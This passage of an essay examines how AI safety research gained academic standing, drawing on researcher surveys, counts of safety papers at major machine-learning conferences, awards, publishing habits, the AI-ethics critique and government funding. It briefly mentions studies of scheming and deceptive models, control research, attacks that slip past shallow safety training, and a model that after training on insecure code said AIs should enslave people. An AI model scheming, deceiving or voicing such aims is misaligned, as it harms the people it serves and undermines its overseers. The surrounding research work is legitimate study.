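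Despite these answers, the statement may still have worked as its organisers intended, by creating common knowledge. That could raise a field's standing even if researchers' answers about safety stayed the same. Testing this would require asking researchers, before and after the statement, what they think their colleagues believe. Grace and colleagues asked one such question, about the date of human-level AI, and only 10% of respondents thought they disagreed a lot with the typical researcher. They published nothing comparable about safety research.

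Senior researchers' views matter more than most because they write the tenure letters. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to take part in the 2023 survey, but those who did were about as worried as everyone else, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, who are the most likely to act as referees, the share was somewhat lower, at 48%.

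### What worried researchers most in 2024

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a 2024 survey that seems at first to contradict this. The researchers identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

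The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for a probability of extinction. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was also named more often than existential risk.

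The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, so each of these percentages was bound to be small. The researcher who did most of the sorting acknowledges in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Worries about superintelligent systems, loss of human agency and unspecified "safety" each had a separate category. Adding those three to existential risk and alignment gives 12%, or slightly less, because one answer could fall into several categories. But merging categories raises the figures for other worries too. O'Donovan and colleagues count nearly 25% who mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, most researchers' greatest worry was something other than losing control of AI.

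Half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, was inevitable. About 5% of this half named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. People who doubted that AGI was coming were more likely to worry about hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The answers show that extinction is more prominent in public debate than among researchers' concerns, but not that researchers consider it negligible, because respondents didn't have to say how likely or serious their second or third worry was. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and considers a flood of fake videos certain could reasonably name the videos.

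### How 70%, 77% and 3% can all be true

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The sample is small, and some of it came from an AI safety fellowship, which may have biased the result. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, excluding them would lower the figure only to about 75%. It is harder to know how many of the other respondents took part because they were already interested in the subject.

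Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a weak commitment. In the same survey, 43% said that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77% had agreed that researchers should be concerned, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably thought that the danger deserved some attention from researchers but less alarm than it was getting.

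O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The match with Field's figure is a coincidence. The AAAI question covers any risk, including biased or unreliable software, and 76% of the respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. So many of them probably wanted safer systems for reasons unrelated to extinction.

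| Survey | People who took part | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | Should society prioritise safety research more than now? | 70% said more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% said existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| Field, published February 2025 | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
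| AAAI members | 475 | Is an acceptable balance of risk and benefit a higher priority than AGI? | 77% said yes |

The same researcher could be counted in every figure in the table except the 3% and 4%. A researcher might want more safety research, think colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, prefer careful design to a race for AGI, and still worry most about fraud. Respondents could support safety on the first, third and fourth questions without giving up any other worry, but on O'Donovan's they had to choose.

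The 2023 survey's results fit the 2024 answers well when the questions are more alike, although the two teams disagree about almost everything else. Grace and colleagues had also asked how much concern each of eleven harmful scenarios deserved. False information came top, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern.

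None of these questions measures academic standing. A professor may want society to spend more on preventing AI disasters and still think that the people now working on it write poor papers. Field came closest to measuring regard for the work by asking whether respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Only 17% agreed. Academics disagreed slightly less firmly than people in industry, averaging 2.29 against 1.86 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. This suggests that few researchers were hostile to safety work in general, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a safety paper over a paper on another subject, or recommend its author for tenure.

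Researchers also seem to have become more familiar with the subject. In early 2022, only about 39% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, about 67% of respondents (and 70% of academics) knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large, and Field's question required more knowledge. More specialised ideas were still obscure, and 63% of Field's respondents either had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, or knew only the name. Reviewers who don't know a field's basic terms may misjudge its papers even if they support it.

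### The dispute over framing

The main criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that their questions encourage alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that human-level AI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

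Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the most serious threats to humanity.

Grace (2025) answers most of these points in *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to respond more than others. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, which means few quit in protest at the questions. On funding, Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it pays respondents $50 each, which is meant to attract people with no interest in the subject.

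Grace's best evidence comes from people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that figure. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample but a weaker one to the charge of biased wording, because people who have barely considered a question are probably the easiest to sway by its wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the wording. Grace doubts that the effect would be so large among researchers, but nobody seems to have tested it on them.

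Grace and colleagues list several surveys in which other teams' questions produced different impressions. In a 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up, while 17% were pessimistic. These differences are a reason not to treat the median of 5% as a precise measurement, though none of the results shows that it is wrong.

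The criticism applies much less to the safety-priority question, which respondents could answer without assuming that human-level AI would arrive or estimating a probability. But the question was broad. Someone who cared only about interpretable models or better AI policy could answer "more", so the 70% cannot all be counted as supporters of research on extinction. The wording was almost the same in 2022 and 2023, so any bias it created towards "more" should have raised both figures about equally. Correcting for that bias would still leave no clear rise between the two years.

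Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. Her objection is fair, because the survey was presented as representing AI researchers generally. The omission matters less for the standing of safety research in machine learning, which depends mainly on people who review for the conferences Grace included.

Grace criticises the 2024 survey in turn, putting its response rate at 4%, although O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. O'Donovan's team counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited, while Grace counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed, or 4.3%. About 14% of the people Grace's team reached in 2023 finished its survey. O'Donovan's team offered no payment and acknowledges that its respondents probably differ from AI researchers as a whole. A low response rate could skew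 the answers in either direction, though, and worried researchers could be over-represented in either survey.

### Surveys since 2024

Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published. In the *FAQ*, which AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that they were "coming soon", and a reader later asked for them in a comment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that put an extinction question to AI models, still took its wording from the 2023 survey. This is only weak evidence that the 2024 results were unavailable, since the wording changes little from one survey to the next. A fourth set of answers would show whether opinion moved too slowly for a survey in October 2023 to detect.

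Results from newer expert panels can't fill this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, started a panel in 2025 that questions the same experts repeatedly. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been "rapid", then reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected to the wording.

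Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years under existing practices. "Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. The team sought people with experience of AI risk, many of whom work on policy and governance, so their answers are poor evidence of what the machine-learning professors who review papers and write tenure letters think. The latest broad survey of that group with published results dates from July 2024.

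## Safety papers at the main conferences, and which kinds were accepted

Accepted papers are a harder test of standing than survey answers, because researchers have to spend months on the work and reviewers then have to approve it.

The fullest count of safety papers is by Silva and Oduro, published in November 2026. Both are critics of AI safety, which they think has drawn attention away from racial harm. Their count covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, with 97.5% from the seven main conferences and the rest from three smaller conferences on AI ethics.

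### How Silva and Oduro counted

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted every paper into one of four classes by its title and abstract: safety, ethics, the reliability of narrower or already deployed models, and everything else. Silva and Oduro instructed it to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because a later stage could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover those left out. It put 3,172 papers in the safety class. Another version of the model then reread these with longer instructions and classified safety as each paper's main aim, an equal aim or a side note. Removing the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

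To check the results, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family, Gemma 4, on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. Because most papers pass the side-note test, two models guessing at the same rates would still have agreed on it about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is 0.46 for this test.

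One of the authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On the side-note question, the author sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. At the first stage, the author sided with it in only 12 of 30, judging that it had wrongly kept the other 18 papers. This is not too worrying, because the second stage exists to remove such papers. But the only judge had a stake in the study, and the check could not find papers that both models got wrong.

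The method also infers a paper's purpose from its abstract, and other safety researchers may have been as discreet about their motives as Hendrycks and colleagues were in 2021. Some of the later growth could therefore come from people who were already doing this work and began to describe it as safety. This relabeling would make the growth in research look larger than it was, although a new willingness to use the word would itself be a sign of better standing.

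### From 34 papers to 1,282

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

AI ethics had 318 papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, so safety passed it in the last year of the count.

The conferences grew quickly too, but that explains little of the 2024 increase in safety papers. At the 2023 share of 1.5%, the 14,513 papers of 2024 would have included about 216 on safety. There were 580, so the larger share accounts for about 364 of the 420 added papers. Conference growth mattered more in 2025. At the 2024 share, there would have been about 806 safety papers that year, so the rise in share accounts for about 476 of the 702 added papers.

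A second count gives almost the same shares. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and puts safety at 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. For 2026, without NeurIPS, the figure is 8.3%. The first count came from a critic of the field, while this one came from supporters, with a grant from BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety. However, both used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes, so an error in the models or the classes would affect both counts.

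One rule in Silva and Oduro's scheme probably inflates the rise, but it cannot account for most of it. They count research on attacks as reliability work if the target is a narrow image-recognition model, and as safety if the target is a large language model. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have entered the safety count just by changing targets. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and defences against such attacks make up 549 of the 2,182 papers. Even if all 549 had appeared in 2025, removing them would leave safety with 3.6% of that year's papers, about seven times its 2020 share.

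Neither count includes rejected papers, so they don't show whether reviewers became more willing to accept safety papers. Most of the growth probably came from more submissions. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 20% and 30% of all papers throughout the period. If reviewers accepted 25% of safety papers in 2025, and safety made up the same share of submissions in 2020 as in 2025, they would have had to accept only about 2% of safety papers in 2020 to produce the 13-fold difference in share. Even hostile reviewers are unlikely to have rejected that many. More submissions are still evidence of better standing, since few supervisors let a student spend months on a paper that they expect reviewers to reject. But they are weaker evidence than a higher acceptance rate would be.

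### Other definitions give other totals

Safety papers were more common under a looser definition. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University finding that about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers that their searches found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that make a classifier fail. Such problems were respectable academic topics long before Hinton left Google.

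*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the co-authorship study, also used a broad definition. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the results. They found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the safety papers in their own data. They had classed only 27% as safety papers and 31% as reliability work. Another 32% had no safety, ethics or reliability focus, often because the search had matched a word like "conservative" used in a technical sense. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Researchers evidently agree much more on what counts as ethics research than on what counts as safety research.

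| Count | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, reported by DailyAI | Safety, broadly defined, among all AI papers | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety of highly capable systems, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 of 69,290 (3.1%) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Nearly the same definition, three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794 (4.2%) |
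| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, among papers on generative AI | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 (12%) |

The last row comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study covers only papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five large companies and six leading American universities, so its 12% is not comparable with a share of all NeurIPS papers.

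The definition of a safety paper affects the trend as well as the total. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 responsible AI papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences accepted 35% more papers overall in 2024. The two sets of conferences are not identical, but responsible AI papers seem to have grown no faster than the conferences themselves. The surge was limited to papers on the safety of large language models and other highly capable systems.

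### Why the jump came in 2024

In the three-conference count, safety's share was already growing by about half each year, from 0.7% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2023. At that rate it would have reached about 2.3% in 2024, but it reached 4.2%. Conference deadlines narrow down when the extra growth happened.

| Conference | Papers due for the 2023 meeting | Papers due for the 2024 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | August 2022 | August 2023 |
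| ICLR | September 2022 | September 2023 |
| ICML | January 2023 | February 2024 |
| ACL | January 2023 | February 2024 |
| NeurIPS | May 2023 | May 2024 |
| EMNLP | June 2023 | June 2024 |

About 31% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's 2023 total were from AAAI and ICLR, whose authors had submitted them before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Another 27% were from ICML and ACL, whose deadlines came less than two months after its release. EMNLP, with about 10% of the papers, was the only main conference that year with a deadline after the 30 May statement, about three weeks later. Authors submitted every main-conference paper of 2024 after both events. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is therefore consistent with either event as the cause.

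The deadlines for the early 2024 conferences make language models a slightly better explanation for the rise than the statement. Researchers had two and a half months between the statement and the AAAI deadline, and four months before ICLR's. That is enough for a quick project, but not for a professor to reconsider the subject, find a willing student and then do one. By contrast, ChatGPT had been available for at least eight months by those deadlines. Academics also need a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to study its inner workings or retrain it. Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA in February 2023 and released Llama 2 to almost anyone in July, so a university group with modest computers could now experiment on a fairly capable chatbot. But the yearly totals combine all the conferences, so they don't show whether the rise had already begun at AAAI and ICLR.

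### What the reviewers accepted

The papers' topics are better evidence of what caused the growth than their dates. Work on extinction or loss of control made up very little of what the conferences accepted, though it should have gained most if endorsement had driven the growth.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
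| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

The top three topics account for 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, and the bottom four together for 28 papers, or 1.3%.

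That 1.3% probably understates research on advanced AI. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main topic and left out the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of models appear. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and 37 were about the theory of how ideal agents behave. Both topics come directly from worries about very capable AI, and adding them raises the share to about 8%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a higher share for the four rare topics, 101 papers or 4.3% of its total, partly because it includes 2026. By any of these figures, research on the feared catastrophes is a small part of the safety work at these conferences.

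Reviewers may not be to blame for this. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, whether or not a conference had accepted them. None was about control, and only one was about deliberately building a misaligned model to study it. The companies did not need a reviewer's approval to publish such work, so either they had done very little of it or they had kept it private. Safety evaluations, however, made up 11% of the papers, which suggests that some research of this kind existed but appeared outside the main conferences.

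The mix of safety papers also changed as the field grew. In 2020 about 56% of them were about understanding models. By 2025 this had fallen to about a third, and about 60% were about attacking, constraining or testing models. The number of papers on the theory of ideal agents hardly changed, from 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, but their share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared". This theory is the oldest and most philosophical part of alignment research, and the part most closely tied to the arguments about extinction.

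Public access to language models and the commercial value of the research explain this pattern better than endorsement of AI safety's concerns does. Anyone with a chatbot can try to bypass its safeguards, and a company can use the results to fix its product. Alignment training, which relies mainly on human feedback, makes models more useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues found that improving this feedback was the largest topic in the companies' safety research, with 39% of the papers. Interpretability has less obvious commercial value. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and readily produces publishable papers.

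The accepted safety papers also look like ordinary machine learning papers. Silva and Oduro found that 94% relied on automated measurements, such as a benchmark score, and about 1% studied people. Of the abstracts, 37% did not mention any harm. A reviewer who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could judge most of these papers on their experiments alone.

Safety papers also came increasingly from people outside the established safety field. In the three-conference count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had identifiable links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked for 2026. The search missed an estimated tenth of the links, far too few to explain the drop. Safety organisations published more each year, but other researchers took up the subject much faster. The warnings may have made it respectable. It is equally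 possible that language models had become the main thing to study and that safety was one of the questions people naturally asked about them.

The topics of the accepted papers show that the conferences did not make much more room for work on extinction, but endorsements such as Hinton's may still have drawn people into safety research. A student who took up the subject because of Hinton would probably have chosen a question that reviewers already liked, such as one in interpretability, and the paper's topic would not show that motive.

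### Prizes, tracks and journals

In July 2024 ICML gave a best-paper award to Khan, Hughes and colleagues for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They studied how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, the central problem of scalable oversight. In their experiments, two strong models read a text and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A weaker judge, who could not read the text, then chose between the answers. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. ICML also placed the paper in a session of talks called "Alignment", a word that most of Gates's interviewees had not recognised two years earlier.

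Khan and colleagues' paper, which was about future systems, was one of ten best papers that year. Safety made up around 4% of accepted papers, so one award in ten was more than its share, but a single prize could easily be luck. ICLR then gave one of its three outstanding-paper awards for 2025 to work showing that safety training mostly alters the first few words of a chatbot's reply, which leaves the chatbot open to attacks that get past those words. This second paper was about a weakness in current products, so prize committees, at least, were willing to honour both kinds of work.

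ICML also gives a "Test of Time" award for lasting influence. In 2024 it went to DeCAF, a ten-year-old paper on image recognition, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). Few safety papers from the main conferences are old enough to compete for the award.

AAAI has had a special track for alignment papers since its 2025 meeting, which makes it more likely that reviewers will know the subject. But safety still has no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* points out, whereas AI ethics has had two since 2018. Not having a separate conference may help young academics in the field, because hiring committees in computer science value the main conferences most. About 97% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at the seven main conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers.

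General science journals matter less in machine learning, but publishing in them impresses deans and colleagues in other departments. Ethics research appeared in them before safety research did. In 2024 *Nature* published a study showing that language models make covertly racist judgements about people based on their dialect. In January 2026 it published a paper on misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by saying that AIs should enslave people. This finding is much closer to the old fears about AI than most of what the conferences accept.

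### Work that skips peer review

Many safety researchers still publish on company websites, preprint servers and web forums, partly because they want to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years". Researchers who expect human-level AI within two years may see little point in waiting for peer review. Other machine learning researchers also post their papers before review, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins.

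Reviewing in computer science also has a poor reputation. It is unpaid and takes a lot of work, and so many academics passed the job to ChatGPT that ICML condemned the practice in its rules. On LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum, a researcher can get detailed comments from interested people within days.

Companies have further reasons to avoid journals and conferences, or not to publish at all. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors. Details of a defence can help people get around it. Staff may also not want the bother of writing a paper.

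This way of working has made other academics suspicious. Researchers in language processing complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored the established conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of scheming AIs with the attempts 50 years earlier to teach language to apes, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They noted that a small, close-knit group who already expected dangerous AI had written most of the scheming papers. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than scorn because they take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

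Outside review would put some of the work in front of people who don't share the authors' assumptions. It would also force authors to cite what others had done, which is most of what the language-processing researchers were asking for. It would not solve every problem, because if a conference sent a paper on scheming to three enthusiasts, they would read it just as enthusiastically.

Company research may also be published selectively. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before release. The employee said most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both sources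 are unnamed and worked at the same company. If they are right, published company research leaves out an unknown number of unwelcome findings, and peer review of the rest would not reveal them.

Company research has still been influential. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities they studied. They had to collect Anthropic's papers from its website because OpenAlex, a large index of academic literature, contained none of them. Academics can therefore build on this research and cite it constantly while distrusting how it was published. Professors who submit safety research for peer review are also competing for citations with companies that have better access to the models and don't have to wait for reviewers.

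### The complaint from AI ethics

Silva and Oduro made their count to support an argument about whose suffering the field takes seriously. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all humanity. They think AI safety does the same when it treats a rogue AI as a catastrophe but racial discrimination as mere "bias".

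One study found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Across safety and ethics research, 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of these were at the three small ethics conferences. The study cited several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, worked badly for people who speak African American English. Those papers presented the problem as one of ethics, but a safety method that harms some of its users is also faulty by safety researchers' own standards, so one would expect them to study it.

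The counts are less damning than they look because Silva and Oduro's definitions put most research on social bias in the ethics class. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the wording of every abstract, whatever its class, and found that only 3 of the 254 papers on race described the harm in the language of safety. This check avoids the problem with the definitions, but a sensible division of labour would produce the same result. If ethics researchers study discrimination and safety researchers study loss of control, few papers will do both, even if nobody thinks discrimination is unimportant.

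Whether that division is fair depends on whether safety has grown at the expense of ethics, and at the conferences it apparently has not. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers roughly tripled. At the seven main conferences alone, 4.2% of papers in 2025 were on ethics, almost exactly the six-year average. Safety overtook ethics because it grew faster, and the conferences expanded quickly enough for both to have more papers. If the conferences stop growing, the two fields may have to compete for places.

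Emily Bender made the broader complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and Roytburg and Miller note that critics say it also diverts talent and funding. Counts of conference papers can't test that, but they do show that very little of the safety research at conferences concerns such disasters. Most of it studies the language models that people already use, so the critics' picture of a field preoccupied with extinction fits its public statements better than its papers. Silva and Oduro see this too, and therefore also complain that safety researchers neither study the catastrophes they warn of nor pay much attention to the people AI harms today. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics, and the safety figure hardly changed as the field grew.

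Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers about ethics research, that its calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but often give someone who trains a model nothing specific to change. This helps explain why conferences that reward measurable improvements accepted red-teaming papers so readily. It is a weak reason to value ethics research less, because a harm can be serious even if it is hard to measure with a benchmark.

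Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose to reduce the hostility by defining safety broadly again. They argue that tying safety to extinction drives away researchers who care about it for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general. Their review supports them on one point, since much of the peer-reviewed work did not need those arguments. But a broader definition would not satisfy Silva and Oduro, who worry that safety would absorb research on race without changing its own terms. A broader definition would also obscure whether research on extinction had gained any standing, because thousands of papers on noisy data would count as safety research too.

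Safety and ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's work in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, more of them from ethics than from safety, and 59 tried to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks and review panels drawn from both fields. Their data suggest that this may be easier than the public quarrel implies, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection had used the vocabulary of both.

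## Government attention and research grants

Governments took up AI safety within months of the 2023 warnings, and their interest can help academics in ways that Hinton's signature cannot. Ministers who want a scientific report have to ask scientists to write it, and the scientists can list the invitation on their CVs. Public institutes that test AI models have to hire people who know how to test them. Grants matter most because they pay for students, academics usually have to compete with each other to win them, and tenure committees can count them. By Hendrycks's figures, an ordinary American grant pays for about one doctorate, so a professor needs several to run a research group.

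Advising a government usually does little for a tenure case. American departments tend to treat it as service, which seldom decides the outcome. British universities have more reason to value it, because the national assessment that guides their research funding based 25% of its 2021 marks on effects outside academia, including on policy.

### The Bletchley summit and Bengio's report

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration named failures of control and of alignment with human intent as possible causes, but did not mention extinction.

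Governments at the summit also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. Its 96 expert contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Among the senior advisers were Hinton and Russell, who shared Bengio's fears, but also Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer Grace's survey, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The report covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control, and noted that experts disagreed about the last of these, with some thinking it implausible.

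AI safety has probably become respectable, since sceptics agreed to work on the International AI Safety Report. Their participation is weaker evidence than it seems, because few academics would refuse a request backed by 30 governments, and advising on a report takes far less time than changing one's research. The second edition, published in February 2026, had more than 100 contributors, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not back it.

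The UK, meanwhile, had built its own institute. Krueger helped to set it up in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and it became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Its first research director was Yarin Gal, who taught machine learning at Oxford. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, later joined him in leading research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now reports a technical staff of over 100 with "priority access to top models", which few university laboratories have. The United States announced a similar institute within its standards agency in the week of the summit. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who ran a safety nonprofit, so the American appointment did less to connect the subject with universities.

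An established professor like Gal risked little by working for the government for a while. For new PhDs, the institutes were mainly another employer, offering interesting work but no route to tenure.

### Who paid for university research

Two of the main grant programmes began before the warnings. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, asked for proposals on aligning deep learning systems. It later gave $15.7 million and names 23 recipients, nearly all at universities. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

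The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, published a call for proposals on 27 February 2023, a month before the pause letter. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. The first applications were due on 26 May, four days before the statement on extinction risk, so neither warning caused the programme. ChatGPT had been out for only three months when the call appeared, and NSF and its philanthropic partners probably needed longer than that to agree on it.

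NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events and methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally, which is close to the research agenda that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues set out in 2021. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of misalignment, among the failures to prevent. NSF's programme excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so it did not drive the growth of red-teaming at the main conferences.

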